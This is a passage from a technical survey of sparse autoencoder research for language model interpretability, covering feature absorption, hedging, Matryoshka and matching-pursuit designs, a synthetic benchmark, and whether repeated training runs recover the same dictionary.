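*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) addresses the variation between inputs by using a small network to predict a separate k for each activation. Most of training uses a smooth version of top-k, so that the network can learn from the reconstruction error, and the final phase uses ordinary TopK. Without a limit, the predicted k would grow as large as possible, so the loss penalises an average k above a target. The researcher still has to choose that target, and one below the true L0 leaves an incentive to hedge.

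## Correlated features, hierarchies and dictionaries that are too small

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an autoencoder on 50 correlated features, and it learned all of them exactly when k matched the data. It had one latent per feature, and no feature depended on another to be active. Both conditions probably fail in language models. A feature for "golden retriever" is presumably never active without the one for "dog", and even very wide autoencoders still seem to miss features.

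### Absorption

A child feature is active only when its parent feature is. For example, the feature for the word "short" is a child of the feature "starts with S". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that an autoencoder can learn a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short", because the latent for "short" already includes the "starts with S" direction. They call this feature absorption.

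In their smallest experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty on four perpendicular features of strength 1 in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features fired independently, each latent matched one feature perfectly. They then made one of the rare features (the child) fire only together with the common one (the parent), still on 5% of inputs. The parent's latent kept the correct atom but stopped firing whenever the child was active, and the atom of the child's latent became a mixture of both features' directions.

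Their proof shows what the autoencoder gains. Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

- the encoder rows are f₁ − δf₂ and f₂;
- the atoms are f₁ and f₂ + δf₁.

If only the parent is active, the scores are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is f₁. If both are active, the scores are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. But when both are active, the scores add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls as δ rises and is lowest at full absorption.

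The sum of the coefficients still falls if the second atom, which is longer than 1 in this proof, is rescaled to length 1. The sum is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

TopK has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but it limits how many latents can fire. Both latents fire for every δ below 1, and only one fires at δ = 1, so full absorption lets another latent fire. Suppose k = 2 and a third, unrelated feature is active along with the parent and child. The true dictionary has to drop one of the three, which gives a squared error of 1. The absorbed dictionary covers the parent and child with one latent and the third feature with the other, so its error is zero. With k = 3, both dictionaries have zero error, so the loss favours neither.

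A sensible average k does not prevent this, because some inputs have more active features than average. *C²R* (2026) includes a lemma that L1 penalties and TopK both strictly favour absorption when reconstruction is equally good. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK autoencoders.

The absorbed dictionary is not clearly wrong. In the example, every input that contains either feature is f₁ or f₁ + f₂. Two features that never occur together, one along f₁ and the other along f₁ + f₂, would produce the same data with fewer active features, so no method could determine from the activations alone which description is correct.

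When feature strengths vary, the tie disappears but the incentive for absorption remains. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary and found that the autoencoder partially absorbed the parent. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent's latent did not fire. Partial absorption also appeared when the child fired without the parent 5% of the time.

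In the fully absorbed example, the parent's atom matches the parent's direction exactly, but its latent fires on only 80% of the inputs where the parent is active, so its F1 is 0.89. The child's latent fires on the inputs where the child is active, but its atom is 45 degrees from the child's direction.

### "Starts with S" in Gemma-2-2B

In a real model, researchers need a test independent of the autoencoder to tell whether a general feature is present when its latent is inactive. For this, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to give the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. They then looked for the matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google's suite of autoencoders for Gemma 2.

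In one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, a "starts with S" latent detected the letter with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction of a "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction.

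Removing the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to spell the word far more than removing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of that latent's atom, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction on this word, and the "short" latent was supplying it. This is evidence that the parent feature was active.

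They turned this test into an absorption rate, the share of correctly probed words on which none of the letter's own latents fire and one other latent carries the letter's direction. Every autoencoder they tested showed absorption, including Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders and the L1 and TopK autoencoders they trained. The rate rose as the dictionary got wider and as L0 fell. The rate probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent fires weakly. It also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter's information to a later token.

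Feature splitting is milder than absorption. One autoencoder had separate latents for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and words that begin with an uppercase "L". Each latent had a clear meaning, and together they covered the letter. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover, and a person could not guess which ones from the inputs on which it does fire.

### Hedging in a narrow dictionary

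Hedging also occurs in a dictionary with fewer latents than features, even when k is not the limiting factor. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the smallest case, an autoencoder with one latent, trained on data with two perpendicular features. The first feature is active on 25% of inputs. Ideally, the latent would represent only this feature.

| How the second feature fires | What the single latent learns | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
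|---|---|---|
| Independently, on 20% of inputs | The first feature alone | None needed |
| Only with the first, on 20% of its inputs | The first plus some of the second | Does not help |
| More often with the first (20%) than without it (10%) | The first plus some of the second | Removes the mixing if strong enough |
| Less often with the first (10%) than without it (20%) | The first minus some of the second | Does not help |

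In the parent and child case, the latent's cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent. The calculation for two features and one latent from the previous section predicts almost the same number. The atom with the lowest squared error tilts from the parent towards the child by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2 × P(both active) / P(parent active alone).

Here tan 2θ = 2 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.5, so θ is about 13 degrees and the child's share is 0.24 times the parent's.

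The penalty fails here because the child is never active alone, so adding some of its direction to the encoder row does not make the latent fire on any new input. When the second feature can fire alone, the added direction causes extra firing, and a strong penalty can outweigh the benefit of adding it. A negative component never causes extra firing, so the penalty does not remove it either.

Even when the features were independent, the decoder's offset learned the second feature's direction at a size of 0.2, which is that feature's average strength. An autoencoder with two latents learned both features correctly in the two cases of ordinary correlation. In the parent and child case, adding a second latent replaced hedging with absorption.

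| | Absorption | Hedging in a narrow dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for each feature | One for only some features |
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Squared error |
| Features affected | Parent and child, or nearly so | Any correlated features |
| Effect on the latent | Encoder row and atom change in different ways | Encoder row and atom change alike |
| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

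To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, then continued training one copy with 64 new latents and another without them. If an old atom had mixed in part of a feature that now has its own latent, that part should leave the old atom. They therefore measured how much of each old atom's change lay along the new atoms, and subtracted the amount that random directions would give. They used atoms instead of encoder rows because absorption changes the parent's encoder row but not its atom.

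In tests on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, every autoencoder showed some hedging, and it was far worse at 4,096 latents and below. L0 had a much smaller effect than width, although BatchTopK autoencoders with a very low L0 seemed to hedge more.

In one case, they added a single latent, which learned to fire on references to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to style sheets and other files. The toy example would predict this kind of general and specific pair.

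A researcher therefore can't fix both problems by changing the width. A wider dictionary hedges less but absorbs more.

### How far the objective is to blame

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a 2026 workshop paper, shows that several failures like absorption and hedging are already present in the population objective, which is the reconstruction loss with its sparsity term, averaged over the whole data distribution. Such failures could in principle also come from a weak encoder, too little data or training that got stuck, but more data cannot help if the wrong directions give a lower loss.

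The paper models each feature as a direction with a positive strength. It judges a candidate atom by how much of the residual, the part of the data that earlier atoms have not explained, projects onto it above a sparsity threshold. A small calculation shows how this can favour a mixture of features. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, adding a unit atom u to the code of a residual r lowers the loss by (u · r − λ/2)² when u · r > λ/2, and the best first atom is the one that lowers the loss most on average.

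For two perpendicular features of strength 1 and a threshold λ/2 of 0.3, the best first atom depends on how often the features occur together. If both are active on 10% of inputs and each is active alone on 5%, it lies exactly midway between them. If both are active on only 1% and each alone on 10%, it is about 6 degrees from one of them. The best first atom is close to a true feature only when that feature mostly occurs without the other. The paper calls a condition of this kind "single-feature event dominance".

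In the paper's analysis, merging (one latent for several features) and splitting (several latents for one feature) are fixed properties of the objective. Absorption develops step by step, because each atom the autoencoder selects changes the residual from which it selects the next. A different early selection can therefore lead to a different final dictionary.

The paper also finds that recovering a feature's direction does not in general guarantee recovering the inputs on which it is active, or vice versa. In absorption, for example, the parent's atom is correct, but its latent fails to fire on some inputs where the parent feature is active. A one-pass ReLU encoder adds further error when a linear score followed by a ReLU cannot approximate the ideal rule for when a latent should fire.

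*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reaches the more favourable result that the global minima of the objective correspond to correct recovery, under conditions that depend on, among other things, how sparse the features are. The two results need not conflict, because features that are almost never active rarely occur together. But language model features fire together often enough that the less favourable result seems more relevant.

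*HiPACE* (2026) works out when merging pays in a family of related features. Suppose n children of one parent are active together, and each child's direction is the parent's plus a perpendicular part of length α. Let each active latent cost λ. Using one latent per child costs λn and leaves no error. Using the parent's latent alone costs λ and leaves an error of α²n. The parent alone is cheaper when

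λ > α²n / (n − 1).

With four children and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.33. Above it, the best dictionary has no latents for the children. *HiPACE* calls this absorption, but it is closer to merging, because the child keeps its own latent in the example from *A is for Absorption*.

These results describe the best possible dictionary under each objective, but Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cautions that trained autoencoders do not necessarily reach the minima for which theory predicts merging. Plascencia trained 3,300 autoencoders on synthetic data to measure how often they recover, merge or split known features. The runs varied how often features were nested, the strength of the penalty and the size of the dictionary, with 20 random starts for each combination.

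### Matryoshka losses

The Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss to discourage absorption. It orders the latents and selects several nested groups, or prefixes, such as the first 128, the first 512 and so on up to the whole dictionary. Each prefix has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss adds up their errors:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the method, tests both fixed prefixes and prefixes that change at random from batch to batch. The early latents tend to learn common, general features, because these reduce the error of every prefix.

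The parent and child example shows why this works against absorption. Suppose the parent is active alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%, and the first prefix has one latent. The average squared error of that prefix is then:

| The first latent | Error of the first prefix |
|---|---|
| Fires only when the child is inactive (absorption) | 0.100 |
| Fires whenever the parent is active, with the parent's direction as its atom | 0.050 |
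| Fires whenever the parent is active, with its atom tilted 13 degrees towards the child | 0.038 |

The nested loss penalizes absorption, but its error is lowest when the atom is hedged, because a small prefix is in effect a very narrow autoencoder. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore argue that Matryoshka autoencoders trade absorption for hedging.

They propose giving each prefix's loss its own weight. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some, so with the right weight the two effects might cancel out. In a toy dataset with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave nearly perfect latents. An ordinary autoencoder showed absorption, and one in which only the inner loss trained the first latent showed hedging.

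On Gemma-2-2B, they used five prefixes of 128 to 32,768 latents and gave each prefix a fixed fraction of the next one's weight. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than equal weights or an ordinary autoencoder on sparse probing, feature splitting and a test of whether latents isolate separate concepts. It still scored well on absorption. Larger fractions did better on a closely related test of concept removal, and they could not explain why. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every family of features.

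A more direct approach builds the hierarchy into the selection rule. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each latent in the upper layers of a tree to a parent latent. The child can fire only if its parent fires, which rules out full absorption between the two. The loss resembles the Matryoshka loss, with each layer and those below it reconstructing the activation together.

Earlier work treated one latent as another's parent if it was active on nearly all of the other's inputs, but Cao and colleagues show that this criterion finds many unrelated pairs. One latent without a clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens and so appeared to be the parent of many others. Another latent, for words about time such as "today" and "morning", had an apparent child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's atom to resemble the direction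 of the child's concept, and report that their autoencoder learns far more coherent pairs than earlier designs.

Other remedies compare activations with one another, whereas the usual loss treats each one separately. *C²R* adds a penalty computed across the inputs in a batch to encourage each latent to cover a whole concept. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) studies vision models, in which neighbouring image patches usually show the same object. Its loss encourages neighbouring patches to share latents, and improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings.

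### Selecting latents one at a time

The matching pursuit autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* has no separate encoder weights. It selects latents by running plain matching pursuit on the learned atoms, which training adjusts to reduce the final residual. Because plain matching pursuit doesn't refit the coefficients of earlier atoms, each new residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the atom selected last.

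Its design suits hierarchies in which parents are perpendicular to their children but features on the same level may overlap. Once the encoder has subtracted a parent, the parent no longer affects the scores of the other atoms, so the encoder only has to choose among the children.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested this on a two-level tree of 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. It compared four designs at fixed sparsity targets while varying the overlap between concepts on the same level, and measured how well the learned atoms reproduced that overlap and the true separation between levels.

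| Autoencoder | Overlap within a level | Separation between levels |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Mostly kept | Lost through absorption |
| BatchTopK | Mostly kept | Lost through absorption |
| Matryoshka | Distorted, with siblings pushed apart | Mostly kept |
| Matching pursuit | Recovered at low to moderate overlap | Recovered at low to moderate overlap |

Matching pursuit also did worse on both measures when concepts on the same level overlapped strongly, and eventually it kept the separation between levels while losing some of the structure within them.

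Selecting latents one at a time does not by itself remove the incentive for absorption. Suppose the dictionary contains the parent's direction f₁ and a combined atom midway between f₁ and f₂. On an input with only the parent, f₁ has the higher score, 1 against 0.71. On an input with both, the combined atom scores higher, 1.41 against 1, and reconstructs the input in one round, while the true dictionary would need two. If there are too few rounds, the combined atom still lowers the loss, so the good result on the tree may depend on having enough rounds.

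The method also assumes that a model's features have this structure. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the autoencoder as a tool for one kind of hierarchy, not as a better design in general, and warns that greedy selection may fail when noise is high.

### Results on 16,384 synthetic features

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, tests all these designs on data that combine superposition, correlation and hierarchy at a much larger scale. Its 16,384 features start with random directions in 768 dimensions, and a short optimisation then reduces their overlaps. On average, a feature's largest overlap with any other feature is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have about this much overlap if it stored a billion features.

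The benchmark chooses the active features and their strengths in three steps:

1. It draws a random number for each feature, with weak correlations between features. A feature is a candidate to fire if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds give the most common feature a rate of 40% and the rarest 0.05%.
2. It applies the hierarchy, which covers 10,880 features in 128 trees. Each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child stays active only if its parent is active, and at most one child of the same parent can be active.
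3. It draws strengths that average between 4 and 5, and scales each child's strength by its parent's.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations. They used L0 values from 15 to 45 (the true L0 is 34) and five random seeds per setting. The Matryoshka autoencoder combined BatchTopK selection with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents.

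The Matryoshka autoencoder had the best F1, at about 0.88, and the best MCC, but it reconstructed poorly. Its scores dropped at low L0, apparently because many latents stopped firing. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but had poor F1 and MCC. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25 and were close on the other measures. For every design, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

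Supervised probes did much better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these had a mean F1 of 0.974. Like a JumpReLU latent, a probe fires when a linear score passes its own threshold. One linear pass can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, and the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 seems to come mainly from what the autoencoder learns without labels. The comparison is not exact, because the probes covered only the most common features and had thresholds tuned for F1.

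Matching pursuit's success in other experiments may not mean that it learned the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features at 16,384. With fewer dimensions, features interfere more, and explained variance fell for every design except matching pursuit. Its explained variance rose, while its F1 and MCC fell. They conclude that its flexible encoder fits the accidental overlaps between features and so reconstructs activations without learning the features.

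Vompa's matching pursuit autoencoder harmed Qwen3-4B's predictions far less than TopK did, but the benchmark shows that an autoencoder can improve in this way and still recover the true features less well. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the good result on the 20-concept tree came from a much smaller problem.

Matryoshka remained best on F1 and MCC, and matching pursuit best on reconstruction, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength of the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most designs and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging. When feature strengths varied very widely, F1 fell for every design because weak features became hard to distinguish from interference. The simple L1 autoencoder had the best MCC in that setting, and they do not know why.

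### Whether a narrow dictionary is a fair test

A dictionary with 4,096 latents cannot represent all 16,384 features, so imperfect recovery was inevitable. F1 and MCC partly correct for this by leaving out features without a latent. But a dictionary that is too small also makes its latents less accurate, because mixing the missing features into them reduces squared error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that the mismatch causes this mixing, and they chose the width for that reason. They argue that an autoencoder for a language model always has fewer latents than the model's unknown number of features, so a useful method has to recover features cleanly despite the shortage. They call imperfect recovery here the problem that researchers need to solve, "not a confound".

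This is a good answer to the objection that the test is unrealistic. It gives weaker support to their broader conclusion that autoencoder design and training are the bottleneck, even when features really are linear directions. Their further tests vary superposition, correlation, firing rates, strengths and hierarchy, but not the width of the dictionary, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from having too few latents. With 16,384 latents, hedging would probably decrease, but absorption would probably increase because two-thirds of the features belong to a hierarchy.

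The level of difficulty is also a guess. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they do not know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy to match a language model, and that real networks may have structure nobody has thought to include. The ranking of designs is probably more reliable than the scores, because it held under most of the changes they tried.

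## Whether repeated training finds the same dictionary

The true features of a language model are unknown, but a researcher can train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting weights and compare the two dictionaries. If both runs had recovered every feature, the dictionaries would be the same except for the order of their latents.

### What agreement can show

Suppose two matched atoms from different runs have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is an angle of 53 degrees. No feature can lie within 26 degrees of both, so they can't both be good estimates of the same feature. They could still be good estimates of two different features, because a dictionary with too few latents must omit some features, and the two runs may omit different ones. Disagreement rules out complete recovery by both runs, but it does not show that any particular atom is wrong.

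Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because two runs can make the same mistake. In the earlier example with two correlated features and only one latent allowed to fire, the atom with the lowest error was 38 degrees away from the nearest feature. Every run that reached the lowest error would find that atom. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) lists high agreement combined with poor reconstruction as a warning sign that k is too small.

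Runs can also agree because they started from the same dictionary. Archetypal autoencoders restrict each atom to a weighted average of fixed reference points taken from the data, and their designers reported unusually stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the runs behind this result had begun with identical dictionaries. They repeated the comparison with random starting dictionaries on Pythia-160M, a small open model. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between an atom and its nearest counterpart was about 0.35 for the archetypal design and 0.17 for ordinary TopK.

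### How to compare two runs

The MCC can be used to compare two runs by putting the second run's atoms in place of the true features. Song and colleagues call this the pairwise MCC. It can be misleading if the activations have a large mean that has not been subtracted. In Brzozowski and Chung's data, subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between the centres of different activation clusters from 0.36 to 0.002.

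The MCC pairs the latents of the two runs one to one, which also makes it possible to compare the runs' codes. Support overlap is the number of latents active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in at least one. If each run activates 40 latents and 30 of them match, the overlap is 30/50 = 0.6. Code distance is the length of the difference between the two codes, divided by their average length. Identical codes score 0, and codes of equal length with no active latents in common score 1.41.

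### Conflicting results on TopK

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of one block of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by atom both paired it with the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents shared 30% of their latents.

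They then trained seven more autoencoders with new seeds. About 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of having no match in each other run, only about 1% would be unmatched in all eight, so the missing matches must be concentrated in particular latents. Some unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

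Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained several SAE designs on 500 million tokens, with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B, and measured the pairwise MCC.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

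The 42% figure is the share of latents that pass a strict test, while 0.82 is an average cosine. This difference in measures explains only part of the gap, because the average similarity in Paulo and Belrose's pair of runs was below 0.72. Latents whose encoder row and atom matched the same counterpart averaged 0.72, and the rest averaged 0.33.

The training setups also differed. Paulo and Belrose used a dictionary twice as wide, and they found that wider dictionaries and larger values of k both reduce the share of common latents. Song and colleagues tried six values of k and reported the most consistent one, which on Pythia-160M was the smallest, 20. They also used the activations passed between layers instead of the output of a single block. But Paulo and Belrose used 16 times as much training data, which should have increased agreement, since they found that longer training does.

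The studies also disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more latents between runs than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity, but this design came last in the table. Dead latents may explain some of the disagreement, because their atoms have no close counterpart in another run and lower the average. Song and colleagues found many dead latents in their ReLU autoencoders and few in their TopK ones.

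A larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose on this point. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 from many different seeds. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did. With ReLU, an L1 penalty and about 62 active latents, 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK at k = 64. However, ReLU reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of the variance to TopK's 89%.

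### Three reasons for disagreement

A theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* helps to separate the possible causes. Under its assumptions, an autoencoder trained on a large sample and one trained on a random part of it end up with the same atoms as the data grow. The assumptions are that the loss on each sample approaches its true average, that training reaches the lowest loss, and that only one dictionary, apart from the order of its atoms, has that loss.

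More training data helps repeated runs find the same dictionary. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close at the smaller sizes. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, so a shortage of data seems unlikely to explain the remaining instability.

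Runs may instead differ because training stops at different local minima, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain their result. *Aligned Training* (2026), by Brzozowski and Chung, fixes the inner product of each encoder row and its matching dictionary atom at 1. With this constraint, runs agreed more closely for both ReLU and TopK, which suggests that part of the disagreement comes from freedom in the encoder's weights.

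Finally, several dictionaries may be equally good. When an autoencoder has more latents than there are true features, two runs can disagree even though both contain good copies of every feature. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The MCC with the true features was 0.95, but the pairwise MCC between runs was only 0.77, because several latents resembled each feature and the extra latents differed between runs.

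Dictionaries can also differ between runs when features share a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 8 active at a time. The first 80 pointed in generic directions and the last 20 all lay in one plane. Latents for the first group reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the second group reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found the plane but represented it with different sets of directions.

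The unstable latents on GPT-2 looked similar. Their atoms occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and these dimensions were much the same from run to run. Unstable latents also fired less often and mattered less for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this shows one way instability can arise, but does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way. As a control, they trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply, so agreement between runs depends on something the language model has learned.

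### A stable dictionary with ambiguous codes

Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes a sparse autoencoder towards the conditions under which sparse data determine their dictionary. Their argument assumes an encoder that returns every k-sparse code exactly. O'Neill and colleagues' theorem on the amortisation gap shows that a one-pass encoder can't do this when there are more latents than dimensions and k is at least 2, so the argument can't explain the consistency that Song and colleagues measured.

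Nelson and colleagues call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data always give almost the same dictionary and almost the same codes, up to order and sign. Their first theorem shows that the codes can differ between runs even when the dictionary is stable.

Suppose k = 2, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), and coefficients can be negative. Either the first two atoms or the last two can produce any vector in the plane. For example, (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. For a larger k, the proof places all the atoms in one k-dimensional subspace that contains two such pairs. It then rewrites any sparse encoder's reconstruction using either the k latents that include the first pair or the k latents that include the second. Both versions have the same error as the original, and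 at least one uses a different support from the original wherever the reconstruction has a component in the plane of the two pairs.

This dictionary is an extreme case. Its atoms span only k dimensions, so it can reconstruct only data close to a k-dimensional subspace, and the alternative encoder uses the same k latents for every input. As Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, sparse coding researchers have long known that some dictionaries leave codes ambiguous. The theorem proves that such ambiguity is possible, but not that it occurs in trained dictionaries.

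### Restricted isometry on observed supports

The classical restricted isometry property rules out ambiguity by requiring the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of every code with up to 2k active atoms. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms to check. Nelson and colleagues define an approximate restricted isometry property that covers only sets the data produce, each made up of the latents active on either of two inputs. The dictionary may change the squared length of any code that uses only latents from such a set by at most a fraction δ. This guarantees nothing about combinations that never occur in the data.

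To measure it with little compute, they take the 2k latents with the largest scores on an input, form the matrix of inner products between their atoms, and compute the average squared deviation of its eigenvalues from 1. Because the atoms have length 1, this equals the sum of an atom's squared inner products with the other atoms in the set, averaged over the set. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it should be about 79/768 = 0.10. They measured 0.10 for TopK on synthetic data with random feature directions but 0.18 on Pythia-160M, so atoms that score highly together on real activations overlap more than random ones do. Adding this quantity to the training loss as a penalty lowered the Pythia value from 0.18 to 0.11, measured with the AbsTopK rule in both cases.

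### The near-identifiability theorem

Their second theorem compares two autoencoders that always activate k latents. It assumes the following:

- Both dictionaries have the approximate restricted isometry property, with δ below 1.
- For every latent, the data contain two supports that have that latent in common and no other.
- For every observed support, the k coefficients vary independently enough to fill a region of k-dimensional space. They can't, for example, always rise and fall in proportion.
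- The activations have bounded length, and both autoencoders reconstruct every one of them to within a small error.

The atoms and the codes of the two autoencoders then approximately match after a single reordering of the latents, with some signs flipped. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

The proof works with the flat patches that supports define:

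1. Inputs with the same support lie close to the k-dimensional space spanned by its atoms. Both autoencoders reconstruct the same inputs well, so each such patch in the first nearly coincides with a patch in the second.
2. Two patches whose supports share only latent i meet along the line of atom i. The corresponding patches in the second autoencoder must meet along a line close to it, and that line belongs to a single atom.
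3. Repeating this for every latent pairs the two dictionaries one to one.
4. The isometry property then turns small differences in reconstruction into small differences between codes.

While formalising the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. The proof needs a varied batch of inputs that share a support in both autoencoders, but the assumption provided one only for the first. They strengthened the assumption to repair the proof. The Lean version also showed that the proof does not need the assumption that the coefficients are the least-squares fit on their support.

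The theorem requires a reconstruction error far smaller than autoencoders achieve. Even if δ were zero, the error on an input of length 1 could be no longer than about 1/(24√k), or 0.007 at k = 40. The average squared errors on Pythia-160M were 0.15 to 0.18, which correspond to errors about 0.4 long. The theorem therefore explains why stability is possible in principle, but the stability of a real autoencoder has to be measured by experiment.

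### Four autoencoders on synthetic and real data

Nelson and colleagues compared four designs, each adding one change to the previous one. They started with TopK, replaced it with AbsTopK to allow negative coefficients, added the isometry penalty, and finally replaced the one-pass encoder with five rounds of

z ← AbsTopK( Sz + W(x − b) ),

starting from z = 0, where S is a learned matrix. With W = Dᵀ and S = I − DᵀD, this would be iterative hard thresholding.

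The synthetic data had 4,096 random feature directions in 768 dimensions, 40 active features per input and no noise. The real activations came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. The dictionary size, activation dimension and k were the same in both cases. The table compares pairs of runs that differ only in their seed.

| Data | Autoencoder | Squared error | Atom cosine | Support overlap | Code distance |
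|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.882 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.557 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK with penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.558 |
| Synthetic | With penalty and multistep encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
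| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia-160M | With penalty and multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

TopK could not do well on the synthetic data because its latents can't represent negative coefficients, and about half of the true coefficients were negative. AbsTopK learned nearly the same atoms in every run, but the supports still overlapped by less than half. To find out why, Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoders and ran orthogonal matching pursuit on the learned dictionaries, which raised the overlap to 0.91. So the dictionaries nearly determined the codes, but the one-pass encoder failed to find them. The multistep encoder fixed this, and its runs were almost identical. On harder synthetic data, with feature directions grouped in clusters, its support overlap was 0.87.

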